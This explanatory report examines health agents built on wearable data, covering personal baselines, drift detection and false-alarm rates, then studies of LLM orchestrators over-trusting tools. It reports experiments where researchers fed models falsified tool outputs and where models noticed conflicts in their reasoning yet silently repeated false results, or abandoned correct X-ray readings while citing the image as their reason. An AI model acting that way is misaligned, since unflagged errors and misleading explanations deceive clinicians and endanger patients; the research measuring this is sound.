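Healthy people differ much more from one another than from their own past. In the data that Quer and colleagues analysed, individuals' average resting heart rates ranged from 40 to 109 beats per minute. The standard deviation was 7.7 between people, but typically only 3 across one person's daily values. Sex, age, body mass index and sleep together explained no more than 10% of the differences between people, so a range adjusted for all four would be only slightly narrower than one range for everyone.

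Suppose a man's resting heart rate is usually 52 beats per minute and an infection raises it to 64. That wouldn't cause concern by population standards, since 95% of men fall between 50 and 80 and 64 is close to the average. But it is 12 beats above his own baseline, which is four times the standard deviation of his usual readings.

A baseline for this purpose does not take long to build. For more than 80% of the participants in the study by Alavi and colleagues, the median after seven nights was already close to the median after three months. But if someone buys a watch because they have been feeling unwell, their baseline may include the illness from the start.

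Personal baselines are worst at detecting conditions that stay constant. One patient monitored by Gabrielli and colleagues had blood pressure that was repeatedly slightly or highly abnormal by standard limits. Because it was stable, they treated it as normal for that patient, and they count their model's ability to adapt to it as an advantage. This adaptation is useful for catching sudden changes, but high blood pressure damages arteries even if the patient has always had it, so a monitor also needs fixed medical limits.

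*Personal Care Utility* (Abbasian, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a design for a health agent, gives the example of a fasting glucose of 115 mg/dL in someone whose usual value is 90. It describes 115 as within the population's normal range, but doctors usually put the upper limit for fasting glucose at 99. The reading would therefore be flagged against either the population range or the person's own baseline. The baseline also shows how much the person's glucose has changed.

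A health agent with a stronger sensor model still needs a baseline. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Wearable Foundation Models Should Go Beyond Static Encoders* that most large models trained on wearable data assign labels to short stretches of signal, so they are poorly suited to estimating personal baselines or following gradual change. Many of the training datasets also lack context such as how people used their devices. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but it suggests that health agents will need separate code to track a person's normal values.

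### How a moving baseline absorbs a slow trend

The simplest such code keeps a moving average. If x_t is today's reading and b_t is the baseline after including it, then

b_t = (1 − a)·b_(t−1) + a·x_t

The constant a sets how fast the baseline adapts. At a = 0.05, today's reading contributes 5% of the new baseline, and roughly the last two weeks contribute half. The system raises an alarm when

x_t − b_(t−1) > 2s

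where s is the standard deviation of the person's daily readings. With s = 3, the alarm requires a gap of more than 6 beats. The rule uses yesterday's baseline so that today's reading does not affect the value it has to exceed.

Now suppose that the person's resting heart rate rises by 0.1 beats a day. An overactive thyroid or worsening heart failure could cause this, and so could a few months without exercise. Writing g_t for the gap x_t − b_(t−1) and leaving out random variation, the formula gives

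g_(t+1) = (1 − a)·g_t + 0.1

Each day, the rising heart rate adds 0.1 beats to the gap between it and the baseline, and the baseline's update closes 5% of that gap. The gap therefore levels off at 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 beats, a third of the 6 beats (2s) needed to trigger the alarm. After 90 days, the heart rate has risen by 9 beats and the baseline by 7. The trend could continue for a year without triggering the alarm. With this baseline, no steady rise slower than 2s × a will trigger it, where a is the 5% daily update. Here that limit is 0.3 beats a day.

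Real readings vary from day to day, so some will cross the threshold anyway. If they follow a bell curve, about 2% of days trigger an alarm when the heart rate is stable, compared with about 9% once the gap has settled at 2 beats. The user gets more alarms, but each looks like an isolated bad night. Many systems ignore single bad nights to avoid false alarms, so they would discard most of this evidence.

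An agent's triggers can also miss gradual changes. The earlier HiMe example was a trigger that fires when resting heart rate is ten beats above last month's average. If the rate rises by 0.1 beats a day, it stays only about 1.6 beats above the average of the previous 30 days, so the trigger does not fire. The language model might have recognised the trend in a chart, but it is not run because the trigger has not fired.

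With a fixed baseline, the slow rise reaches the 6-beat threshold on day 60. But if a healthy person switches to a watch that reads 4 beats higher, their readings stay above the baseline by that amount on average, and about a quarter of all days trigger a false alarm. The seasons have a smaller effect. Quer and colleagues found that average resting heart rate peaks in early January, 2 beats above its low in late July. A baseline fixed in July would therefore produce about four times as many false alarms in January as in July.

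Alavi and colleagues used a third kind of baseline in their main algorithm, the median of all nights so far. It adapts more slowly as the history grows. The table compares these options, assuming the slow rise continues for as long as necessary.

| Baseline | When the slow rise reaches 6 beats above it | After a new watch that reads 4 beats higher |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average, a = 0.05 | Never | Gap halves in 14 days |
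| Moving average, a = 0.01 | Day 91 | Gap halves in 69 days |
| Fixed | Day 60 | Gap stays at 4 beats |
| Median of all nights | Day 120, or earlier if stable nights came before the rise | Gap closes more slowly the longer the history |

No value of a solves the problem, because a baseline that quickly accepts a new watch also quickly accepts a new disease.

### Telling drift from illness

Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, use the term "drift-anomaly ambiguity" for the difficulty of distinguishing a new normal pattern from an abnormality. Data can look partly abnormal during a change from one normal pattern to another, and an abnormality that keeps recurring can look like the start of a new normal pattern. For example, an infection or a firmware update could raise heart rate readings by 4 beats per minute on Monday, and an agent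 could not tell from those readings alone which one had happened.

Classifying changes by their speed does not help a monitor much in deciding which ones to adapt to. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) divides drift into sudden, gradual, incremental and recurrent. Its medical example of gradual drift is a patient whose health changes through ageing or the progression of a disease. A monitor should adapt to ageing and raise an alarm about disease progression, but both are classified as gradual drift.

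Most of the detectors that Khan and Sadaoui tested look for a rise in a classifier's error rate. Measuring that rate requires the correct answers, and a home monitor seldom gets confirmation of whether its user was ill. Other methods compare old data with new and don't require the answers, but Khan and Sadaoui describe them as more prone to false alarms. Still, *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a review of health agents based on language models, warns that agents without any monitoring for drift can get worse without anyone noticing.

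**Two baselines at different speeds.** A system can keep a fast baseline (a = 0.05) and a slow one (a = 0.01) and raise an alarm when the gap between them reaches a threshold. Averages vary much less than single readings, so this threshold can be lower. A threshold of 2 beats is high enough to ignore the normal change between summer and winter, and the slow rise triggers the alarm on about day 48. The new watch that reads 4 beats higher also triggers it, after about 25 days, so the alarm does not identify the cause of a change. Alavi and colleagues ran three algorithms with different baselines on the same people, but they compared the algorithms instead of combining them and looked for infections, not for trends over months.

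**Change-point tests.** These tests add up small differences that would each be too small to trigger an alarm. A common version, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the day's gap divided by s, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. With k = 0.25 and an alarm at S = 8, the slow rise triggers an alarm at around day 45, although the average gap never exceeds 2 beats. The new watch triggers one after about ten days. Alavi and colleagues tested a more complex hourly version with a 28-day moving baseline on Fitbit users. It detected 29 of 40 COVID-19 infections (72%), and 83.7% of its daily results outside the infection periods were correctly negative. Their simpler overnight algorithm did better on both measures.

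AnDri, a method by Park and colleagues, stores a set of normal patterns instead of a single average. A pattern stays active only if it has occurred often enough recently, and the system compares new data with the closest active pattern. If an old pattern returns, such as a person's usual winter heart rate, the system can reactivate it without relearning it. On six real datasets, AnDri matched or beat eight other methods, with the largest gains on single signals whose normal patterns were brief but recurring. Park and colleagues designed the rules for activating patterns partly to keep occasional abnormalities from becoming normal patterns, but an illness that lasts for weeks would probably still occur often enough to become one.

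**Agreement between signals.** A loose sensor usually disturbs one signal, whereas a change in the heart often affects several. *CFD-Guided Detection of Concept Drift in Multimodal Physiologic Signals* (Adewumi, Oladunni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this difference to decide whether a heart classifier should change its prediction. For the ECG and the PPG signal separately, the system compares the change in the classifier's internal representation with the change in the signal's strength. It considers the drift harmless if the representation changes little relative to the signal's strength and too little to alter the classifier's answer. If both signals indicate harmless drift, the system keeps its prediction, and if both indicate a real change, it updates it. If they disagree, the system uses the person's breathing signal to decide, or flags the case as uncertain if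 that signal is poor.

The system classified 88% of cases correctly on one set of hospital recordings and 96% on another, which was better than general drift detectors that had not been tuned for the task. Adewumi and colleagues simulated the drift by adding distortions to the recordings, and they decided in advance which kinds counted as harmless, so the scores do not measure how often the system recognises real deterioration. One set consists of eight-minute recordings, which cannot contain drift over months. The tiebreaker also treats normal breathing as evidence of harmless drift, but some dangerous heart rhythms leave breathing normal at first.

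**Logged context.** The most direct solution is to record events that can shift a baseline. Suppose a person with a resting heart rate of 70 beats per minute starts taking a beta blocker, which lowers it to 60. An infection then raises it back to 70. A system using the old baseline would miss the change, but one that started a new baseline on the day of the first dose would detect a rise of 10 beats per minute. The same approach works for a new watch or a firmware update, which a device can log automatically. Abbasian and colleagues' design uses medication logs to separate the effects of drugs from those of food in people with type 2 diabetes. They illustrate it with a scenario covering one day of a patient's life and have not tested it in a trial.

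An orchestrator may also mistake an illness for the effect of something else in the log. People catch infections in the same week that they travel, drink or get vaccinated, and an orchestrator that finds one of these events may not consider infection. A wrong entry in the patient profile would make this worse. *VitalAgent* (2026) describes an agent that limits this risk when monitoring for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to strokes. The agent uses fixed criteria to decide whether the ECG warrants an alert, and the language model only assesses the alert's urgency. The model cannot cancel an alert because of a plausible but wrong explanation, but it also cannot remove a false alarm.

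### One test a day for a year

False alarms add up quickly when a monitor tests every day, even if the person's baseline is stable. Suppose a monitor runs one test a day with 99% specificity on a person who stays well all year. The expected number of false alarms is 365 × 0.01, or about 3.7. If the results are independent from day to day, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^365, or 97%. Testing five signals separately would produce about 18 false alarms a year. A single daily test would need 99.97% specificity to average one false alarm every ten years.

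The 2-standard-deviation rule is less specific than the test in this example. If readings follow a bell curve, it gives a healthy person about eight false alarms a year.

Requiring several abnormal days in a row reduces the number of alarms, but it is much better at removing alarms caused by random noise than alarms with harmless causes that last for several days. Readings on neighbouring days are not independent. Quer and colleagues counted episodes in which at least three consecutive measurements within five days were more than two standard deviations above the person's recent average. If days were independent, almost nobody would have had such an episode, but the median was three per person over up to two years, and at least one person had 17. Something real must have caused most of these episodes, whether an infection, a week of bad sleep or a change in the device, but they had no medical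 records and could not tell which.

An alarm that calls an ambulance has to meet a far stricter standard. *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* describes a Google feature that calls the emergency services if the wearer's pulse stops. In two prospective studies, it made one unintended call per 21.67 years of use. That is a low rate for a test that runs all day, but a million users would still generate about 46,000 unintended calls a year. The feature also missed about a third of the cardiac arrests that researchers simulated by cutting off blood flow to the arm. A German rescue foundation has warned that false calls from smartwatches' fall detection tie up emergency services that others may need, according to heise online's *Google Pixel Watch 3 detects cardiac arrest and alerts rescuers*.

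### False alarms and missed illness in the field

Alavi and colleagues tested personal baselines in the field, enrolling 3,318 people in 2020 and 2021 and sending daily alerts to 2,117 of them. Their main algorithm, NightSignal, showed a red alert when a person's overnight heart rate stayed about 4 beats per minute or more above their median on successive nights. Of 84 people with COVID-19 and enough data, 67 (80%) had a red alert in the three weeks up to their first symptoms, or up to their positive test if they had no symptoms. Fifty of the 84 were infected before they enrolled, so the researchers ran the algorithm on their past data and got similar results.

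Some of the 67 alerts were probably coincidences, because three weeks is long enough for an alert to occur by chance. People who tested negative had an average of 1.30 red days in a three-week period, compared with 3.42 for people with COVID-19. The longer alerts in the negative group lasted three to four days on average, so at least a quarter of that group's three-week periods probably contained an alert. The difference between the groups shows that the algorithm does detect infections, but the infection caused the alert in fewer than 80% of cases.

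Outside the infection periods, 12.3% of daily results were red, which would be 45 days a year for someone with a result every day. The averages per three-week period imply about 20 red days a year, perhaps because many nights had no data. Not all of these alerts were errors, since participants linked many to stress, alcohol, hard exercise, travel or other infections, and vaccination also triggered some. Red alerts were 1.4 times as common over the winter holidays. In a survey, 73% of those who received alerts found the frequency acceptable. But the study did not allow the app to give medical advice, and people may tolerate fewer alerts from an agent that tells them to get tested or see a doctor each time.

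Eight of the 66 people with symptoms had no alert in the three weeks before or after their symptoms began. Alavi and colleagues suggest that some had unstable baselines, some had too small a rise in heart rate, and others had not worn the watch enough. The researchers were looking for infections that develop within days, so the study provides no evidence on how many illnesses that develop slowly such a system would miss.

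The home study by Gabrielli and colleagues covers patients with chronic conditions but is much smaller. A geriatrician confirmed 30 of 32 alerts as real abnormalities and attributed the other two, both among the three alerts about sleep quality, to sensor faults. These are good results, but only one doctor judged the alerts, and he or she saw an explanation written by GPT-4o beside each one, which may have made the alerts more convincing. Nobody searched the remaining data for events the system had missed, and no severe events occurred during the study.

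A smartwatch's sensitivity to atrial fibrillation in validation studies is a poor guide to how many of its alerts are correct. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, a meta-analysis, found a pooled sensitivity of 95%, with 66% for Fitbit and more than 93% for Apple and Samsung watches. In *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches*, 85 people with an average age of 64 wore Samsung watches and an ECG patch for two weeks. Fifteen received an alert, and the patch showed no atrial fibrillation in ten of them. These ten people had 35 false alerts, including 13 in one person. Noisy light signals during a normal rhythm caused 19 of the alerts, and harmless or less serious irregularities such as extra beats caused 11. The people with false alerts also reported lower physical well-being and less confidence in managing their symptoms, but this finding is weak because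 there were only ten of them.

Missed cases are the larger problem for high blood pressure. Apple's validation found that its watch's hypertension feature misses about 59% of people with undiagnosed hypertension and falsely alerts about 8% of those without it, according to University of Utah Health (2026). If 20% of users have undiagnosed hypertension, a user who gets an alert has a 56% chance of having it, and one who gets no alert still has a 14% chance. Jordana Cohen of the University of Pennsylvania, who led a study of the feature's likely effects across the US population, warns that people who get no alert may be falsely reassured. An orchestrator could easily add to that false reassurance by writing "no signs of high blood pressure" in a monthly summary.

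When users do act on their readings, doctors may disregard the data. In *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, Boxall (2026) describes several medical appointments and emergency visits within a month, prompted partly by data from his wearables. Every doctor, nurse or paramedic he showed the data to said such devices were not very reliable. They ran their own tests and found nothing wrong. He now wonders whether years of tracking have made him too aware of small changes that may not matter.

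## How the language model decides which module to believe

A doctor who doubts a watch's readings can run another test, but an orchestrator often has only the reading, its own view of the photo or data, and perhaps a second module that disagrees with the first. If the orchestrator always accepts a module's output, it passes on all of the module's errors, but if it rejects any output that looks odd, it loses the specialist skill it called the module for.

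Researchers who study how people use automation distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as telling someone that a harmless mole is probably melanoma because the classifier flagged it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check code for security flaws, applies this distinction to agents. Most of the experiments below measure errors of commission.

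### What the orchestrator would need to know

Suppose an orchestrator classifies 75% of skin photos correctly by itself, a classifier gets 90% right, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree when exactly one of them is right. Only the classifier is right on 22.5% of photos (0.90 × 0.25) and only the orchestrator on 7.5% (0.10 × 0.75), so the orchestrator should use the classifier's answer whenever they disagree. Now suppose dataset shift lowers the classifier's accuracy to 60% on photos taken at home. Only the classifier is then right on 15% of photos and only the orchestrator on 30%. The orchestrator should now use its own answer when they disagree, even though the classifier's output looks the same as before.

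The orchestrator therefore needs both the module's error rate and its own on people and images like those it is assessing. To be more accurate than the better of the two, it also needs some sign of which one is wrong in a particular case, such as a blurred photo or a disease that the classifier has no label for. In the first example, choosing perfectly between their answers would give 97.5% accuracy, since both are wrong on only 2.5% of photos. Gan and colleagues trained their X-ray agent to make such choices, but many orchestrators receive only a description of what each tool does.

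A fair test has to count both rejecting correct advice and accepting wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both in doctors who answered questions first alone and then with a language model's advice. When the doctor was wrong and the model right, the doctor adopted the model's answer 64% of the time. When the doctor was right and the model wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 65% of the time. A supporting citation raised the first figure from 34% to 77% but lowered the second from 92% to 35%, so citations made doctors more trusting without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Many experiments on agents measure only how often the agent accepts a false output, so an agent could score perfectly by ignoring its tools.

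### False results from search, summaries and code

The largest of these experiments was not about medicine. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models three tools and altered what the tools returned. Their adoption rate is how often an agent repeated the false content in its final answer. Their override rate is the adoption rate on questions the agent had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

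| Tool | What the researchers changed | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Put a plausible wrong answer into the results | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent that summarises documents | Replaced one main claim with a false one | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | Multiplied or divided each number by up to 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

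Absurd errors fooled the agents less often. When the search results contained an answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents still repeated it in 12.6% of runs. A medical classifier's errors are usually plausible, so the higher rates for plausible errors are more relevant to health agents.

A high adoption rate may reflect sound judgement, because search results are normally a better guide to recent events than a model's memory, and a real code executor almost never gets a multiplication wrong. The prompts also told agents to use the code executor. Errors on facts that never change are harder to excuse, and the override rate for these facts in search was still above one half. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results. The experiment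 shows that these models provide little protection when a tool fails, and medical classifiers fail far more often than code executors.

Stronger models were also vulnerable. Yang and colleagues ran 90 of the search questions on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Adoption rates ranged from 49% to 59%, and override rates from 33% to 40%. The override rates are imprecise because they cover only the questions each model had answered correctly without the tool. The labs have since released newer models.

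In another test, seven models answered questions about a long document that only a sub-agent had read. When one decisive sentence in the sub-agent's report was false, the models gave the matching wrong answer 95% of the time. They had little reason to doubt the report because they had not read the document. A health orchestrator is in the same position when it receives a one-line summary of a scan or a month of heart data. Better judgement cannot fix this unless the orchestrator can also look at the underlying data.

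**Detecting an error without correcting it.** Two versions of the Qwen model expose their full reasoning, so Yang and colleagues could check whether the models had detected a problem when they repeated false results from the code executor. The smaller model repeated false results in 355 runs. Its reasoning mentioned some conflict in 312 of them and contained the correct value in 259, but it did not warn the user in any. The larger model's reasoning contained the correct value in 111 of 173 such runs, and it warned the user in 12. The correct values are stronger evidence of detection than the conflicts, which include remarks about rounding and formatting.

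Across all models, only 4.2% of false answers in the search and code tests came with a warning. One model, Muse, gave most of the warnings, and without it the figure was 1.5%. The absence of a conflict warning from a health agent is therefore poor evidence that its modules agreed.

### False findings about medical images

Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, ran a very small medical version of this experiment, testing four Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model first answered from the image alone. It then received the opposite of the true finding, either from an image-analysis tool it had called or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The last two columns show how often the model gave up a correct answer.

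| Model | Correct from the image alone | Gave up a correct answer after the tool's false finding | Gave up a correct answer after the "radiologist's" false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.4% | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.0% | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.2% | 7.7% | 76.9% |

Claude Opus 5 appears to have the best judgement about the tool because it mostly ignored the tool's findings. In 16 of 18 cases, it gave the same answer whether the finding was true or false. It had answered five of the 18 questions wrongly without the tool, so true findings could have helped. Sonnet 5's figure also overstates its judgement, because in seven of 15 cases it never called the tool and so never saw the false finding. In the other eight, it gave up its correct answer 37.5% of the time.

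The radiologist's supposed opinion changed most answers in every model. Roy and colleagues point out that they varied both the claimed source and whether the finding came as a tool result or as ordinary text at once. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, six models adopted 40% of false calculations from a code executor but only 2% when the user supplied the same numbers, so models do not simply trust text more than tools. They may have learned to trust code executors on arithmetic and radiologists on X-rays, which would be reasonable, but neither study tests this explanation. The risk for a health agent connected to medical records is that it trusts an old or mistaken doctor's note over a correct reading of a new image.

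When models gave up a correct answer, their explanations almost never mentioned a conflict, and most cited the image as the reason for the new answer. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that the diaphragm had its normal dome shape, with no sign of overinflated lungs. After receiving the false opinion, it reported overinflated lungs and a diaphragm that had lost its dome, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". A clinician reviewing only the final explanation would see what looked like a confident reading of the image.

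People also defer to wrong AI output. Roy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions cut correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Having a clinician check the agent therefore helps less if the clinician sees the agent's answer first.

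### When two X-ray tools disagree

An orchestrator that calls two modules will detect when they disagree, but it still has to choose between them. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (Huai, Yang and Li, 2026) studied this choice on 618 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The orchestrator, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, could consult two medical image models, MedGemma and Lingshu. When the two disagreed and one was right, the untrained orchestrator chose the right answer 54.0% of the time, and the trained version, called TEA-CXA, did so 63.8% of the time.

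The published percentages imply 174 such disagreements. Choosing between the tools at random would be right half the time, and with only 174 questions, 54.0% is too close to 50% to show any skill. Lingshu was slightly more accurate than MedGemma overall, and always choosing its answer would have been right in about 56% of the disagreements. Over all 618 questions, the untrained agent with both tools scored 69.3% and Lingshu alone scored 70.2%, so the second tool and the orchestrator's judgement together did not improve accuracy.

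Huai and colleagues describe a case in which the untrained agent chose Lingshu's answer over MedGemma's short, correct one, probably because Lingshu had given a longer explanation. Length is a poor guide to accuracy, but an orchestrator that has no information about its tools' error rates has little other basis for choosing between them.

In training, the agent tried siding with each tool and received a reward when its final answer was right. This raised its overall accuracy to 73.8%. More than half of the additional correct choices came from one group of 29 disagreements, on questions where Lingshu was clearly the better tool. On the largest group, where the two tools were about equally accurate, the trained agent chose correctly only 56% of the time. It seems to have learned mainly which tool to prefer for each kind of question, and much less about how to recognise individual errors. Such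 a preference could become harmful after dataset shift. Huai and colleagues did not test this, because they trained and tested on different questions from the same benchmark.

### Do stronger models defer more or less?

Wang and Vemuri (2026) reported in *When the Tool Decides* that stronger language models defer more to a tool. Their tool was a graph neural network, a model that labels an item partly from its links to other items. It sorted scientific papers into 40 subjects using the citations between them. Wang and Vemuri gave the tool to Qwen models of different sizes and measured how often the agent's answer matched the tool's. Agreement averaged 60% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 97% for 3 billion, and 98% for 7 billion.

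Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer false results. This was true for web search in all five pairs of models that differed only in size, but the pattern was weaker for the other tools. For example, the larger of OpenAI's two open models adopted 58% of false results from the code executor, and the smaller one adopted 55%.

These findings can be reconciled because Wang and Vemuri counted agreement with all of the tool's answers, including correct ones, whereas Yang and colleagues counted only the adoption of false ones. A model that gets better at using a good tool will agree with it more often, and most of the increase in agreement came between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, a range in which larger models were still improving at using the tool properly.

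Deferring to the graph network was also usually the right decision in the citation task. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter agent was right on 16% to 42% of papers, depending on how closely a paper's subject matched those of its neighbours, while the network was right on 30% to 71%. Two models from other families, Mistral and OLMo, agreed with the network only 53% and 60% of the time and were less accurate as a result, scoring 32% and 36%, compared with 49% for the network alone.

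A model's existing knowledge probably explains much of the remaining difference. Larger models have learned more facts and make fewer arithmetic errors, so they have a better basis for rejecting a false search result or calculation. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted false results more often for fast-changing facts and for papers published after the models' training, where they had less knowledge to draw on. In the citation task, even the largest model had little basis for rejecting the tool's output. Knowledge doesn't explain every result, though. Claude Opus 5 resisted the false tool best, even though it was the least accurate of the four Claude models without the tool.

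For a health agent, the effect of a stronger orchestrator may therefore vary by module. The orchestrator might well reject an impossible heart rate or a drug dose ten times too high. It has less evidence for spotting a skin classifier's mistake about a rash, unless it can read the photo well itself.

Wang and Vemuri also estimate how much deference hurts performance by comparing the agent with an ideal selector that always picks the best available answer. For papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject, the agent scored 71% and the ideal selector 93%. This gap overstates the effect of deference, because the selector could also choose answers from a separate agent that could look up the subjects of neighbouring papers, which the agent with the graph network could not do. But the agent did have access to an anomaly score, which its instructions described as a sign that the network was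 more likely to be wrong. In 83% of queries, it made only one call and took the label without checking the score. A health module should therefore attach its warnings to the result, so that the orchestrator does not have to request them.

### Medical tools that find whatever they are asked to find

*MEISSA* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of errors made by a small medical agent trained for the study. In one, the agent was asked whether a microscope image of a fungus showed gastrointestinal tissue. It used a segmentation tool, which marks the part of an image that matches a phrase, to look for "gastrointestinal tissue". The tool marked an area of 121,312 pixels, and the agent wrongly concluded that the tissue was present. In another, the same tool marked 5,192 pixels as "free air" in an image that contained none, and the agent again answered wrongly. The paper classifies both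 as cases in which a tool's false positive overrode a correct visual judgement.

The agent made a more dangerous error on a chest X-ray of a 70-year-old woman with a large teratoma, a kind of tumour, in the left side of her chest. One tool reported no tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that needs emergency treatment. A second described fluid and a partly collapsed lung, and a classifier gave both findings moderate scores. But the agent then asked a fourth tool to locate "tension pneumothorax" and treated the coordinates it returned as confirmation. That tool returns coordinates for almost any phrase, so they were not evidence that the woman had the condition.

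Some tools are designed to show where a finding is in an image once someone knows it is there. When an agent uses them to check whether the finding is present at all, they have high sensitivity but very low specificity. An agent that searches for a disease it already suspects will therefore tend to find it even when it is absent, so each tool needs a separate test on images that do not contain the named finding.

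The agent could also make the opposite mistake and disregard its tools. In another case, it made six tool calls about a normal-looking chest X-ray, which returned clear lungs, low disease scores or no findings. In its reasoning, the agent then described a thickened, irregular airway that no tool had reported, and it chose the wrong answer.

Overall, calling tools every time made this agent worse. On 2,500 chest X-ray questions, it scored 54.2% when it always answered directly and 45.9% when it always used tools. When it decided for each question, it used tools on 28% of them and scored 62.8%, close to the 63.2% that perfect choices between the two approaches would have given. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower score with constant tool use to long contexts and misleading tool outputs on questions that the agent could have answered without tools.

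*MEDVISTAGYM* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in models not trained to use these tools. Across six sets of medical image questions, access to tools lowered the average accuracy of InternVL3-8B, an open model, from 54.7% to 38.9%, while GPT-5 fell only from 67.2% to 64.1%. The researchers examined errors by hand and found faulty reasoning after the tool had run in 74% of InternVL3's errors, compared with 12% of GPT-5's. Many of InternVL3's errors also involved sending a tool the wrong input. Training with the tools raised its accuracy to 63.1%. Because a good module can still make the whole system worse, developers should test an agent with and without each one.

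### What reduces over-reliance

Yang and colleagues tested several added prompt instructions on six models. Telling the models to verify doubtful results with further tool calls lowered their adoption of false results from 75% to 70% in search, from 39% to 35% for summaries, and from 40% to 30% for code, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge worked better for search and summaries, but it also lowered accuracy with truthful tools by three to four points. The test put the instruction to verify at a disadvantage because repeated calls returned the same false answer. Checking an independent source might help more, but rerunning the same skin classifier on the same photo would not.

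In the small radiology study, Roy and colleagues told the models to check automated findings against the image. With this instruction, the share of correct answers that the models abandoned fell from 83% to 50% for Haiku 4.5 and from 43% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6. These drops are encouraging, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

Labelling search results by reliability had little effect on whether models believed them. The six models tested by Yang and colleagues adopted 70% of false answers labelled "Low" reliability, despite an instruction to consider the label. They adopted 75% both when the label was "High" and when there was no label, and 72% when the label was a numerical reliability of 0.10. If medical orchestrators respond the same way, giving them a classifier's error rate will not be enough, and ordinary code should combine that rate with the prevalence of the disease.

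Chen and colleagues wrote rules for the larger model that generated their training examples, including a ranking of tools for each type of question. For an abnormality such as fluid around the lung, the model was to trust the written report first, and then the classifier if its score was above 0.6. Under another rule, the model was not to assume that an external object, such as an ECG lead, was absent because the report didn't mention it, which guards against errors of omission. But a third rule let a high classifier score and a successful location override a report of clear lungs. This turned a wrong assumption into a fixed rule, because the location tool will return a location for almost anything it is asked to find. Chen and colleagues did not test the rules separately, so it is unclear how much the rules helped.

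Training improved the medical agents, but Yang and colleagues had little success using several standard training methods to stop agents from adopting false search results. The best method reduced adoption by 4.7 points and slightly lowered accuracy when the search results were true. Training probably helped the medical agents more because X-ray tools make systematic errors, so an agent can learn when to doubt them, whereas the false search results had no such pattern. An agent's learned trust in a tool is therefore reliable only to the extent that the tool's errors in use match its errors in training.

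Yang and colleagues also found that a simple detector reading the models' internal activity could distinguish true from false code results almost perfectly. Steering the models with this signal made them adopt the tool's results less often but barely improved their accuracy, and strong steering made them less accurate even when the tool was right. The signal might be more useful as an alarm, but they did not test this. It may be much weaker for medical images, where the model often has no correct answer of its own to compare with the tool's.

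**Answering before seeing the result.** People rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it, and *Trusting the Tool* tests the same approach on language models. Answering first is not enough by itself, because all the models in the radiology study by Roy and colleagues did so and many still abandoned correct answers. But if the first answer is stored, an ordinary program can compare it with the module's result. If they differ, the program can request another photo or refer the case to a clinician, even if the orchestrator does not mention the conflict. In the example at the start of this section, where the orchestrator is right on 75% of photos and the classifier on 90%, the program would flag the 30% of photos on which only one of them is wrong and miss the 2.5% on which both are.

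## How one error spreads between modules and into the patient record

A health agent usually has more parts than an orchestrator and one classifier, and an error in any of them can affect the advice. Suppose five modules each handle a case, and each is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are right in about 77% of cases (0.95^5). With ten modules, this falls to about 60%.

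This calculation shows how quickly small error rates add up. But real modules rarely fail independently, and some errors never reach the user.

### Why modules fail together

If five modules each fail on 5% of cases, 95% of cases are free of errors when the modules all fail on the same ones, and 75% are when no two modules fail on the same case. Overlapping errors therefore affect fewer cases, but they also make agreement between modules much weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose two classifiers each answer 5% of yes-or-no questions about photos incorrectly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of the questions, but if they fail on the same photos, both are wrong on 5%. Whenever both are wrong they give the same answer, so an orchestrator that checks one against the other will miss the error.

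Modules often fail together because they share inputs. One blurred photo can cause errors in two skin classifiers. If a person's resting heart rate, sleep score and stress estimate all come from the same light sensor, a loose watch strap can distort all three, and the orchestrator may treat one fault as three signs of illness. Shared training data can also cause modules to fail together. If two classifiers were trained on the same collection of photos, neither will have been trained to recognize diseases missing from it.

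Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the benchmark questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors, so replacing two weak models with two strong ones may not make them better checks on each other. Models from different companies can also share errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and several Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions, and all of them got the same six wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both tended to be highly confident. The sample is too small to show how much of this overlap was chance.

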